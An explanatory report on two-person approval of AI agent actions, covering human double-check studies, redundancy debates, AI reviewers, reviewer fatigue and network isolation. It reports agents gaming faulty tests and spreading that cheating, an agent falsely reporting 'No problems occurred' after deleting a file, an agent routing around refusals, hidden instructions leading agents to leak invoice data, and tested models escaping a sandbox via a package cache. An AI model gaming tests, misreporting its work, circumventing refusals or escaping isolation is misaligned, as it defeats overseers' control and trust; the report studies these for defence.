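Second approvers often don't do the check they are supposed to do. In the observational studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, nurses carried out the required double-check for anywhere from half to nearly all doses. Even when a check is recorded, it may not have been thorough. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, the median participant completed one of the seven parts of a proper double-check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

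Staff also miss errors in the steps they check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports on emergencies acted out by nurses and doctors. In these, 29 drug errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses' check covered the step that was wrong, and neither nurse noticed. Careful checking is especially hard while resuscitating a child, so these results are more relevant to an agent's urgent requests than to its routine ones.

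Zhao and colleagues distinguish independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse's answer prompts the other's. Priming encourages people to confirm what they have just heard, and a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one. The gateway avoids both problems by keeping the two answers separate, but it can't make an approver compare the dose with the readings. One remedy is for each approver to see the readings and enter an acceptable range before the agent's proposal appears. This borrows from Potter, Bellovin and Nieh's cloned machines, where the second administrator has to do the work instead of just endorsing it. The remedy takes longer, and it works only when a person can calculate the answer.

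These are all studies of people checking other people, and the value of N for people who check agents is a separate question.

### Can a second approver make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons.

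One reason is common-mode failure, where a single event defeats all the supposedly separate safeguards. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Similarly, a faulty chlorine sensor that both approvers trust would defeat both of their checks. Another reason is shirking, where people check less carefully because others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. The remaining reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. A plant might give agent B control of more dangerous chemicals because two people check every dose.

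Shirking is the easiest to model because it raises N. Suppose an approver working alone misses 10 percent (N = 0.10), but each member of a pair relaxes and misses 32 percent. Together they miss 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10 percent, so the second approver adds no protection. If dependence is high, an increase in each approver's miss rate from 10 to 17 percent is enough to cancel the gain.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined the numbers in Sagan's illustration of shirking. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and every additional guard lowers the effectiveness of each one by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. But two guards do better than one, because each is 60 percent effective and together they reach 1 − 0.40² = 84 percent. Three reach 83 percent, and each further guard lowers the total. Taken at face value, Sagan's illustration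 supports adding a second approver but not a third.

Bunn was cautious about this result. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total climbs to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon approaches 100 percent and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A water plant could similarly mix known bad requests in with real ones and record which ones each approver misses. The share that the first approver misses gives N, and the share of those that the second also misses gives C.

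Bunn accepted much of the warning and added that sites that want more guards quickly may make existing guards work longer or relax background checks on new ones. There was some evidence that American nuclear plants had done so. A plant that adds a second approver by lengthening everyone's shifts makes the same mistake. Bunn also saw an advantage to adding guards that Sagan's illustration leaves out, since a very small guard force has too few people to run a two-man rule.

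*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode failures made the system backfire as the number of guards grew. Shirking made it inefficient and aggravated the common-mode problem. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire, but it made the system more vulnerable to a common-mode failure. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and field evidence was scarce. Sagan recalled in *Insider Threats* (2017), the record of a panel at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, that his exchange with Bunn had made them both see how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

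Sagan's examples, as Institutional Investor retells them, include an aircraft with two extra engines, either of which could explode and bring it down, and a larger team of bodyguards, which is more likely to include an infiltrator. An extra engine or guard can do harm alone, but if every approver must sign, one approver acting alone can only refuse. Adding a second approver therefore makes bad approvals more likely only by changing how people behave, through shirking or overcompensation.

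Norman adds to Sagan's list the dedicated worker, who props open a locked door because it gets in the way of the job. The Amazon teams that reportedly skipped two-person review before the 5 March outage may be an example. Where a gateway makes skipping review impractical, dedicated workers may lobby for more exemptions instead.

### Collusion and rotation

The model so far assumes honest approvers. A corrupt approver signs whatever the requester wants, which amounts to N = 1, so only the other approver can stop a bad request. If N = 0.10 for an honest approver, one corrupt approver raises the chance that a bad request gets through from 1 percent to 10 percent, and two raise it to 100 percent.

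Organizations often rely on the "four-eyes principle", the business term for involving a second person in a decision, to deter corruption. Laboratory evidence for this is mixed. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) added the principle to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behaviour increased. *Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put two people on the side that offers the bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly. Participants in such games risk a little money and perhaps their place in the experiment, while a corrupt approver at an intelligence agency risks prison. Still, the experiments show that a second person isn't automatically a restraint, since two people can also talk each other into corruption.

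The people an organization trusts to guard its assets are a source of risk. Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. The guide also warns managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that likeable employees are trustworthy.

Honest people can also give in to threats. In December 2004, as Pedersen recounts, a gang took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast and threatened their families. The robbers knew in advance that both officials had keys. The next day both went to work as usual, and after closing time let the robbers into the vault. The gang left with £26.5 million.

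Casinos make collusion harder by drawing the two people from different organizations. Pedersen describes money counts at which a cashier works alongside a member of the state's gaming commission, so the two have different bosses. A water plant could pair one of its chemists with a duty engineer from the regional utility. This should also lower the dependence between them, since they will have learned different habits.

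Rotation goes further by making the pair unpredictable. Suppose the gateway draws two approvers at random from a pool of six, two of whom are corrupt. Of the 15 possible pairs, one contains both corrupt members and eight contain exactly one, in which case the request must still get past an honest colleague. Including honest members' mistakes, and assuming those mistakes are independent, a bad request succeeds about 12 percent of the time. It would succeed every time if the two corrupt members were a permanent pair. The colluders can try again, but every failed attempt puts the request in front of an honest person, so approvers need a way to report a suspicious request as well as refuse it.

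The gateway has to draw the approvers at random. In Microsoft's Intune, a requester in a hurry contacts an approver directly, so a colluder can contact a friend. Selecting approvers late also helps against coercion, because a gang that doesn't know who will be chosen can't tell which two families to take hostage. For very rare actions, an organization can require more people from a wider pool. Pedersen writes that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, needs at least five of 21 or more representatives to recover a key that protects that system.

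Rotation can bring in approvers who are less familiar with the work. If each of them misses 20 percent of bad requests instead of 10, a pair of them misses 4 percent even when their mistakes are unrelated, compared with 1 percent for the regular pair. A small plant may have only three people who understand the dosing well enough, and it would do better to rotate among those three than to add less qualified people. Rotation also doesn't help with a shared blind spot, such as the sensor that the whole staff trusts.

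### Can an AI model be the second approver?

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, costs little and is available at any hour. GitHub already lets an AI reviewer count as an approver.

In 2006 and 2007, CADET II, the British breast-screening trial mentioned above, compared two readers with one reader aided by software that marks suspicious spots. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* gives similar cancer detection rates, 7.02 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.06 with two readers. But the software led to more recalls, 3.9 percent against 3.4. These results may not carry over to AI reviewers, even though today's models are far more capable. The software in the trial only advised an experienced reader who still examined every image, and no one was trying to deceive it. It also had nothing in common with whatever caused the tumours, whereas an AI reviewer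 may be the same model as the agent it reviews.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when copies of one model work together. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

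The researchers then required each coding agent to get approval from a dedicated reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager before its part counted as finished. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A statistical analysis attributed most of the gap to teams less often testing the complete program, discovering the harm and trying to fix it. Agents tended to stick to their own part and leave the rest to others, much as Sagan's guards and some pairs of nurses do. On another task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and this explanation fitted less well. All the models came from Anthropic, so a reviewer model from another company might do better.

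The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anything, and having the manager write down the safety requirements. Both approvers of agent B's doses should still be responsible for the whole action and work from the same written limits. If the chemist checked only the dose and the engineer only the pumps, each error would get only one check, and N² would go back to N.

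AI reviewers can be very good at recognizing plain violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or violate its instructions by writing code just to satisfy the test. An AI model reviewing the submissions approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so N = 0.006, much better than the 0.10 in the examples above. Code written to fool a test is probably easier to recognize than a dose slightly too high for the afternoon's flow, but an AI reviewer may well be better than a tired person at catching errors this obvious.

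An AI reviewer may protect less against attacks than against ordinary errors. If a supplier's manual contains hidden instructions and both the agent and the AI reviewer read it, the same text can take control of both. Their failures under that attack are almost completely dependent, even if the reviewer has a low N on ordinary errors. A human approver might also believe the false manual, but won't obey a command hidden in it. Insiders can't bribe a model, but an administrator who can change its instructions controls its vote. A requester with that access needs only one other person's approval.

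For high-sensitivity operations, the AI reviewer should be added to the two human approvers and should only be able to refuse requests. If it catches half of the bad requests that both people miss, half as many get through. It also increases wrongful refusals. If each of the three reviewers wrongly refuses 5 percent of good requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent of good requests are refused, up from 9.75 percent with two reviewers. It would be best to hide the AI reviewer's verdict from the approvers until they have answered, because seeing that it approved a request may lead them to check less carefully.

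Vaid's experiments also show that a wrongful approval, and to a lesser extent a refusal, can change what agents propose next, whereas the model treats the number of bad requests as fixed. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the shared record listed as accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Of 172 agents that saw a cheat after the AI reviewer had ruled on it, nearly always by rejecting it, 59 still cheated. Fourteen percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, while none did with an empty record.

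The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so we don't yet know how often this would happen with chlorine doses. Even so, hiding agents' past requests and verdicts from one another is an easy precaution, because agents don't need to see them and the gateway can keep that log for people only. Restarting the agent also helps. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, 39 percent cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had not. Within a single continuing conversation, 70 percent cheated after an accepted cheat.

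## How well people review what agents ask to do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Testing whether people read the requests requires showing them one they should refuse.

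Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. In the notation used for pairs of approvers, N was 0.86, compared with 0.10 in the earlier examples. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

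The testers had less to lose than an engineer working on a live system, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product, an automated checker that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline over a session may be due to fatigue, or people who click without reading may reach their fiftieth request sooner.

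Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An earlier version of its checker let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded that anyone who carefully reads every request would arguably lose protection by switching to the checker, but few people seem to read that carefully.

Many users have turned off some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. OpenAI found the same habit among internal users of its coding agent, Codex, where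 "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

### Why people stop reading

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests. The usual way to avoid them is an "always allow" button, which widens the agent's permissions without anyone deciding that it should have more.

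For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

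Familiarity was the main reason for paying less attention. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Psychologists call this habituation, in which people gradually respond less to a signal that keeps arriving without consequence. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Frequent requests and deadlines add to the problem. Another interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and a third interviewee, who had three hours left to deliver a piece of work, had no intention of reading anything.

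In the survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine. Agent B's proposals all share a format, so a dose that is wrong for the afternoon's flow looks much like the last hundred that were right.

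Combining the two safeguards could weaken human review. In the same survey, Salerno and colleagues report that 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is reasonable for a programmer whose agent works on a disposable copy. At the water plant, where the pumps are inside the air gap with the agent, the same willingness would be an example of Sagan's overcompensation.

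*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files or had flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had given too little information, with six reports in both groups. Because people post about problems and not about uneventful sessions, the collection can't be used to estimate how often review fails. But it does show that people who turned off approval requests often knew the risk and preferred it to answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

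### Commands that hide their effects

Careful reading helps only if the request contains the information the reader needs. Most requests show a command, but the same command can do very different things. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run "cargo build", a routine instruction to assemble a program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the build can read the user's private login key and change the user's command-line settings. Even an expert couldn't tell this from the request.

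A chemist may also be unable to judge a request written as a pump command. "Write 240 to register 17" may be a correct dose or ten times too much, depending on the units the controller expects. A chemist can judge a request to "raise chlorine from 1.8 to 2.4 milligrams per litre for two hours".

Even a request with a clear effect can be the last step of something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files and the file name is ordinary, so the request breaks the user's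 rule only because of where the file's contents came from.

Agent A could do the same with a briefing for an allied agency. If an early step copied informants' names into the draft, two approvers who see only "send briefing to approved partner" would have no reason to refuse.

### What happens when reviewers see more

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people review requests. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four interfaces and asked each person to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them harmful. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect in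 one place. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the rule.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
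| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked events and combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Compared with the short description, the full log cut approvals of harmful requests by more than 22 percentage points and more than doubled the time per decision. Organizing the facts may have reduced these approvals further, but the experiment was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organized screen than with the log (95 percent credible interval, 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The difference in refusals of harmless requests was also uncertain. Reviewers with the organized screen decided about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference nearly reached zero.

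When the harm depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, the organized screen made no difference. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through four others. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a diagram of the chain might work better, but they have not tested one.

These reviewers were also alert because half of what they saw was harmful. At a real plant, nearly every request is fine, and an approver may go weeks without seeing a bad one. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among routine requests, worked in more realistic conditions and did much worse. The two groups differed in many other ways, so the rarity of bad requests can't explain the whole gap.

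### Fewer requests can still mean more approvals

If reviewing many requests tires people, one remedy is to ask less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways to do this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent each participant the other ten. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

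People who answered all 18 requests approved 40.3 percent of the excessive actions. Those who saw only the ten requests the model picked approved 46.1 percent. Those with their own rules saw 10.9 requests on average and approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions that reached them.

That last figure is partly high because anyone who chose "never" for private data would not see a request to read messages, which left more permissive people to answer it. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. Of all the excessive actions in the group with rules, including those that the rules stopped or allowed automatically, 60.4 percent went ahead. The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, which put off the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer.

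Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a person who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group alone after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. And 18 requests in about 11 minutes is too few to show how a full shift affects attention. So the experiment doesn't refute the evidence on fatigue, but it does show that having fewer requests to review doesn't automatically make people review them more carefully. They may assume that any request that reaches them has already passed some kind of check.

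### One reviewer is not a trained pair

All three experiments tested people who decided alone, and Salerno and colleagues asked individuals about their own habits. None of this work tested two trained people who must both agree. Professional plant chemists with a duty to refuse may do far better than volunteers, unless they shirk.

The single-reviewer results can only be used to estimate how two reviewers would perform if we assume how dependent their mistakes are. With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, N was 0.24. Two such reviewers would both approve about 6 percent of harmful requests if their mistakes were unrelated, and about 15 percent at THERP's high level of dependence. They would also block up to 26 percent of harmless requests. With N at 0.86, as in Anthropic's test, two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would still let through about 75 percent of dangerous commands. A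 second approval adds very little when reviewers don't read the requests, so a plant should fix that before adding one.

### What the gate should show and ask

A gate should send approvers few requests, and most of the reduction should come from written rules. Yan's participants mostly set their rules to "ask", so whoever writes agent B's policy should settle as many kinds of action as possible in advance. Salerno and colleagues warn against letting software infer such rules from past clicks, because a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If approvers have accepted 200 similar doses, people have reason to consider a standing grant, but the gateway should not create one itself.

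Another way to ask less often is to let the agent work on a provisional copy. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, users had to answer fewer requests and the agents succeeded as often as before. This approach would suit agent A's draft summaries. It can't replace approval for agent B's doses or for opening a secret file, because nobody can undo adding chlorine to water or reading a secret.

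For the requests that remain, the approvers' screen should state each request's consequence and link it to evidence. The organized screen that Hossain and colleagues tested is a workable layout. For agent B, the screen might read: "Raises chlorine from 1.8 to 2.4 milligrams per litre for two hours. With the last three changes, the dose has risen by 0.9 since morning." Each number would open the sensor reading or log entry behind it.

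The agent must not write that statement. In the cases from Zhong and colleagues where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing were wrong 68 percent of the time and gave a false account 11 percent of the time. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automated checker reads, because a persuasive justification could mislead the checker. When Anthropic left in both those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the checker did worse on the real cases of overstepping. That result concerns a model, but people can also be persuaded. If approvers want the agent's explanation, the gateway could show it only after they have recorded a first judgment.

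Software that compiles the statement from logs can be wrong too. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2 percent of 120 test cases in which an agent was about to break a rule. For rule-breaking that built up over several steps, it detected 86.2 percent, but only 63.8 percent when some log entries were missing. The screen should therefore show when a record is missing. An approver who sees "origin of this file unknown" can refuse or investigate, while a confident but incomplete statement may lead them to approve. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice a false statement, which they say is a necessary next experiment.

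The same monitor can also block clear violations before anyone sees them. When it did so in the study, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. The agents were small models and the attacks were scripted, so a plant shouldn't expect the same rates. Automatic blocking is still sound, because it leaves approvers more attention for cases that need judgment.

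Approvers also need to see whether an action can be undone. Zhong and colleagues found that users could not fully recover their losses in 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether a rollback is possible and how it would work, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it is not possible. Approvers at the water plant might need to know that treated water reaches the first houses in 40 minutes and can't be recalled after that. Such warnings have to stay rare, because approvers will get used to a red banner too if it appears on every dose.

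Approvers need more than one way to refuse a request. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. Agents usually look for alternatives when blocked, which is often helpful. An approver should be able to choose between refusing this dose and refusing any increase until somebody has checked the sensor. The gateway can enforce the second kind by rejecting later proposals of the same sort.

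### Testing the approvers

A plant can't tell from these measures whether its own approvers still read the requests, but it can get some hints from its logs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might document their agents, suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes. A two-second approval is a bad sign if careful volunteers took half a minute to review the same request. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the agent may be making good proposals.

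The direct way to measure how well people review requests is to plant bad ones among the real ones, as suggested earlier for measuring N and C. Hsu and colleagues describe a version in which the system stops each planted proposal before it can take effect. The AWS test requests described earlier show only that approvers are reachable, since someone who approves everything would pass.

In the two-person procedure, the gateway would create the false proposal, send it to both approvers in the usual form, and keep a hidden mark that prevents the gateway from issuing a credential for it. The proposal should also be harmless if the mark fails, such as a dose that is plainly wrong for the conditions but still safe to drink. The gateway should show the approvers the result immediately so that they can learn from a miss. It should not send tests during an emergency.

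The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because using only easy ones would inflate the catch rate. A misplaced decimal point tests whether the approvers are paying attention. A dose that suited yesterday's flow tests whether they compare the dose with the readings. A request based on a sensor that has reported the same value for six hours tests whether both approvers overlook the same kind of problem.

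Suppose agent B sends 40 requests a day for approval, one real request in 1,000 is bad, and the gateway plants one bad request as a test for every 50 real requests. Approvers would see a real bad request about every 25 days and a planted one on most days. This frequent practice may keep them alert, since refusing becomes a normal part of the job. If so, the measured catch rate holds only while the tests continue.

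The plant would need about two months to collect 50 results. If an approver missed five, the estimate of N would be 10 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. Estimating C takes much longer because only the tests that the first approver missed count, and five are too few for a useful estimate. Collecting 50 such cases would take about 500 tests, or about 20 months at this rate, so a plant would benefit from pooling its results with those of similar plants.

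A poor result should change what the agent may do. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how its approvers behave, regardless of what its settings require. If the evidence shows that they approve requests by reflex, the agent counts as one that handles whole tasks by itself and asks for help only when it is uncertain. A water plant in that position should narrow agent B's permitted doses to a range that is safe without approval, and widen it again only when the approvers catch the planted errors.

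## How an agent runs on an isolated network

Isolation restricts even actions that the gateway never sends to the approvers. Its strictness depends on the setup, and vendors use words such as "isolated" and "sandboxed" for setups that permit very different things.

### Degrees of isolation

| Arrangement | What the agent can still reach | What separates the agent from the internet |
|---|---|---|
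| Filtered internet access | Approved outside addresses | The rules of a filter |
| Internal intermediary | A service in the organization that fetches things from outside | The intermediary's software |
| Private network with no outside route | Machines on the same network | The settings of the network equipment |
| Physically separate machines | Machines on the same side of the gap | Somebody would have to connect a cable or carry data across |

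NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers a network filter mandatory for agents and would block all outgoing connections except those to known-good addresses. Its main worry is malware that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. A filtered agent can still use a model in a vendor's data center, search approved websites and download software. The filter checks where data goes but usually not what it contains, so if agent A could write to even one approved site, it could put an informant's name there.

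With an internal intermediary, the agent makes no outside connections of its own. The usual example is a package cache. Packages are ready-made software components that people publish online, and many companies keep copies of them on an internal server. The agent requests a package from that server. If the server has no copy, it downloads one from the public library and passes it on.

A private network with no outside route also has a package server, but that server can't download anything. *Agent Sandboxing*, from OpenHands, a company that makes software for coding agents, recommends copying only the needed packages to an internal server and replacing outside services with local imitations. If a package is missing, the agent's task fails. Someone has to add packages to the server, and if it downloads updates from the internet every night instead, it becomes an intermediary between the agent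 and the internet.

A private network's isolation depends on its settings. One wrong firewall rule, or one laptop connected to two networks, can open a route that nobody notices for months. No setting can create a route between physically separate machines, though a person can still connect them.

An organization's own machines aren't isolated if they are managed from an outside cloud. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) describes two versions of a system that customers run in their own buildings. In the connected version, the control plane, which is the software that manages all the other software, stays in Microsoft's cloud. In the disconnected version, it runs on the customer's premises. Google's air-gapped product similarly needs no connection to Google or the internet, even for management (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed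 Cloud air-gapped racks*). Agent A would need one of these disconnected systems, because whoever controls the control plane can change what the agent's machines do.

Software can also imitate isolation on a single computer. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) ran small language models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a pack of cards, in a part of the operating system that could connect only to itself. A test request to the outside failed, as intended, and the models and document search worked without a network. The paper acknowledges that this setup did not reproduce the dangers of a real air gap, such as insiders, removable media and physical tampering. It would still be a good test for agent A before it moves to the isolated network, because it reveals any hidden dependence on the internet.

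### Why an indirect path means there is no air gap

A package cache that downloads on request doesn't meet the technical definition of an air gap that Synac reproduces, because it is connected to the outside and transfers data automatically. The agent can't contact the internet directly, but it can send requests to a machine that can. The separation therefore depends on the cache's software having no flaw that would let a request do more than intended.

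Each shared service adds risk. Suppose an isolated network has ten services with outside connections, such as those for packages, time signals and software licences, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A capable agent is also likely to find more of these flaws than an ordinary program, which doesn't look for them.

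NIST's glossary defines a system's *logical perimeter* to include all intended users who receive its output, directly or indirectly, without "a reliable human review by an appropriate authority". It notes that the place where this review happens is commonly called an air gap. If agent A's summaries went automatically to an allied agency, that agency's staff would be inside the perimeter even if they never logged in. If two people reviewed each summary first, the perimeter would end at that review. Isolation therefore depends partly on the quality of the review, and approvers who signed without reading would extend the perimeter to the agency's staff again.

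### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing in an environment without direct internet access had reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had considered the environment "highly isolated". The environment was meant to allow network access only for installing packages through an internal cache, so it belongs in the row for internal intermediaries in the table above.

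Security specialists disagree about how surprising this was. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it an ordinary failure to isolate systems, because every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. Web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually escape a sandbox, and they plan for it. OpenAI replies in effect that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the flaws involved were previously unknown. The two views are compatible, because a sandbox can pass its tests and still depend on one piece of software having no undiscovered flaws. That dependence becomes riskier as models get better at finding flaws.

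*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes one possible air-gapped design, in which the models would run on dedicated equipment with no physical connection to the internet or other computer systems. Several experts called for physical separation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", and Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developers should definitely consider it. Both work for firms that sell security services, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Alspach also asked OpenAI whether it was considering an air gap.

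In response, OpenAI said in July that it was tightening controls on its infrastructure, even though this slowed research. In August, it said it had paused one kind of training for its newest models and was putting risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It also said it had built controls meant to ensure that the failure of a single program or supporting service doesn't by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. This is a much better standard than relying on one cache, but several failures together could still open a route, whereas an air gap is supposed to leave none.

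The company also now requires monitoring software that reads the models' written reasoning during training and tests in which capable models use tools. This software was not running during the July test, and OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. People had also missed warnings. One internal team had noticed forbidden internet access as early as late May. On an isolated network, even a failed attempt to contact an outside address should set off an alarm, because no legitimate program there has a reason to make one.

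### What agent A needs inside

A hosted agent gets most of what it needs from services that its users never see. On an isolated network, the intelligence agency has to provide all of these services, and there are many. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the components of Google's isolated system that the US Department of Defense has cleared for secret data, and AI models are a small part of the list.

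The model itself is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To answer a question, the computer must hold them in fast memory, so the size of the model largely determines the hardware. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion parameters at the common precision of 16 bits needs 140 gigabytes of memory, plus more for the documents it is reading. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, a method called quantization, cuts this to 35 gigabytes but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The models on the Raspberry Pi had at most 7 billion parameters and needed about 4 gigabytes at this precision. The researchers limited the models' answers to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which is enough to state a fact but not to write an intelligence summary.

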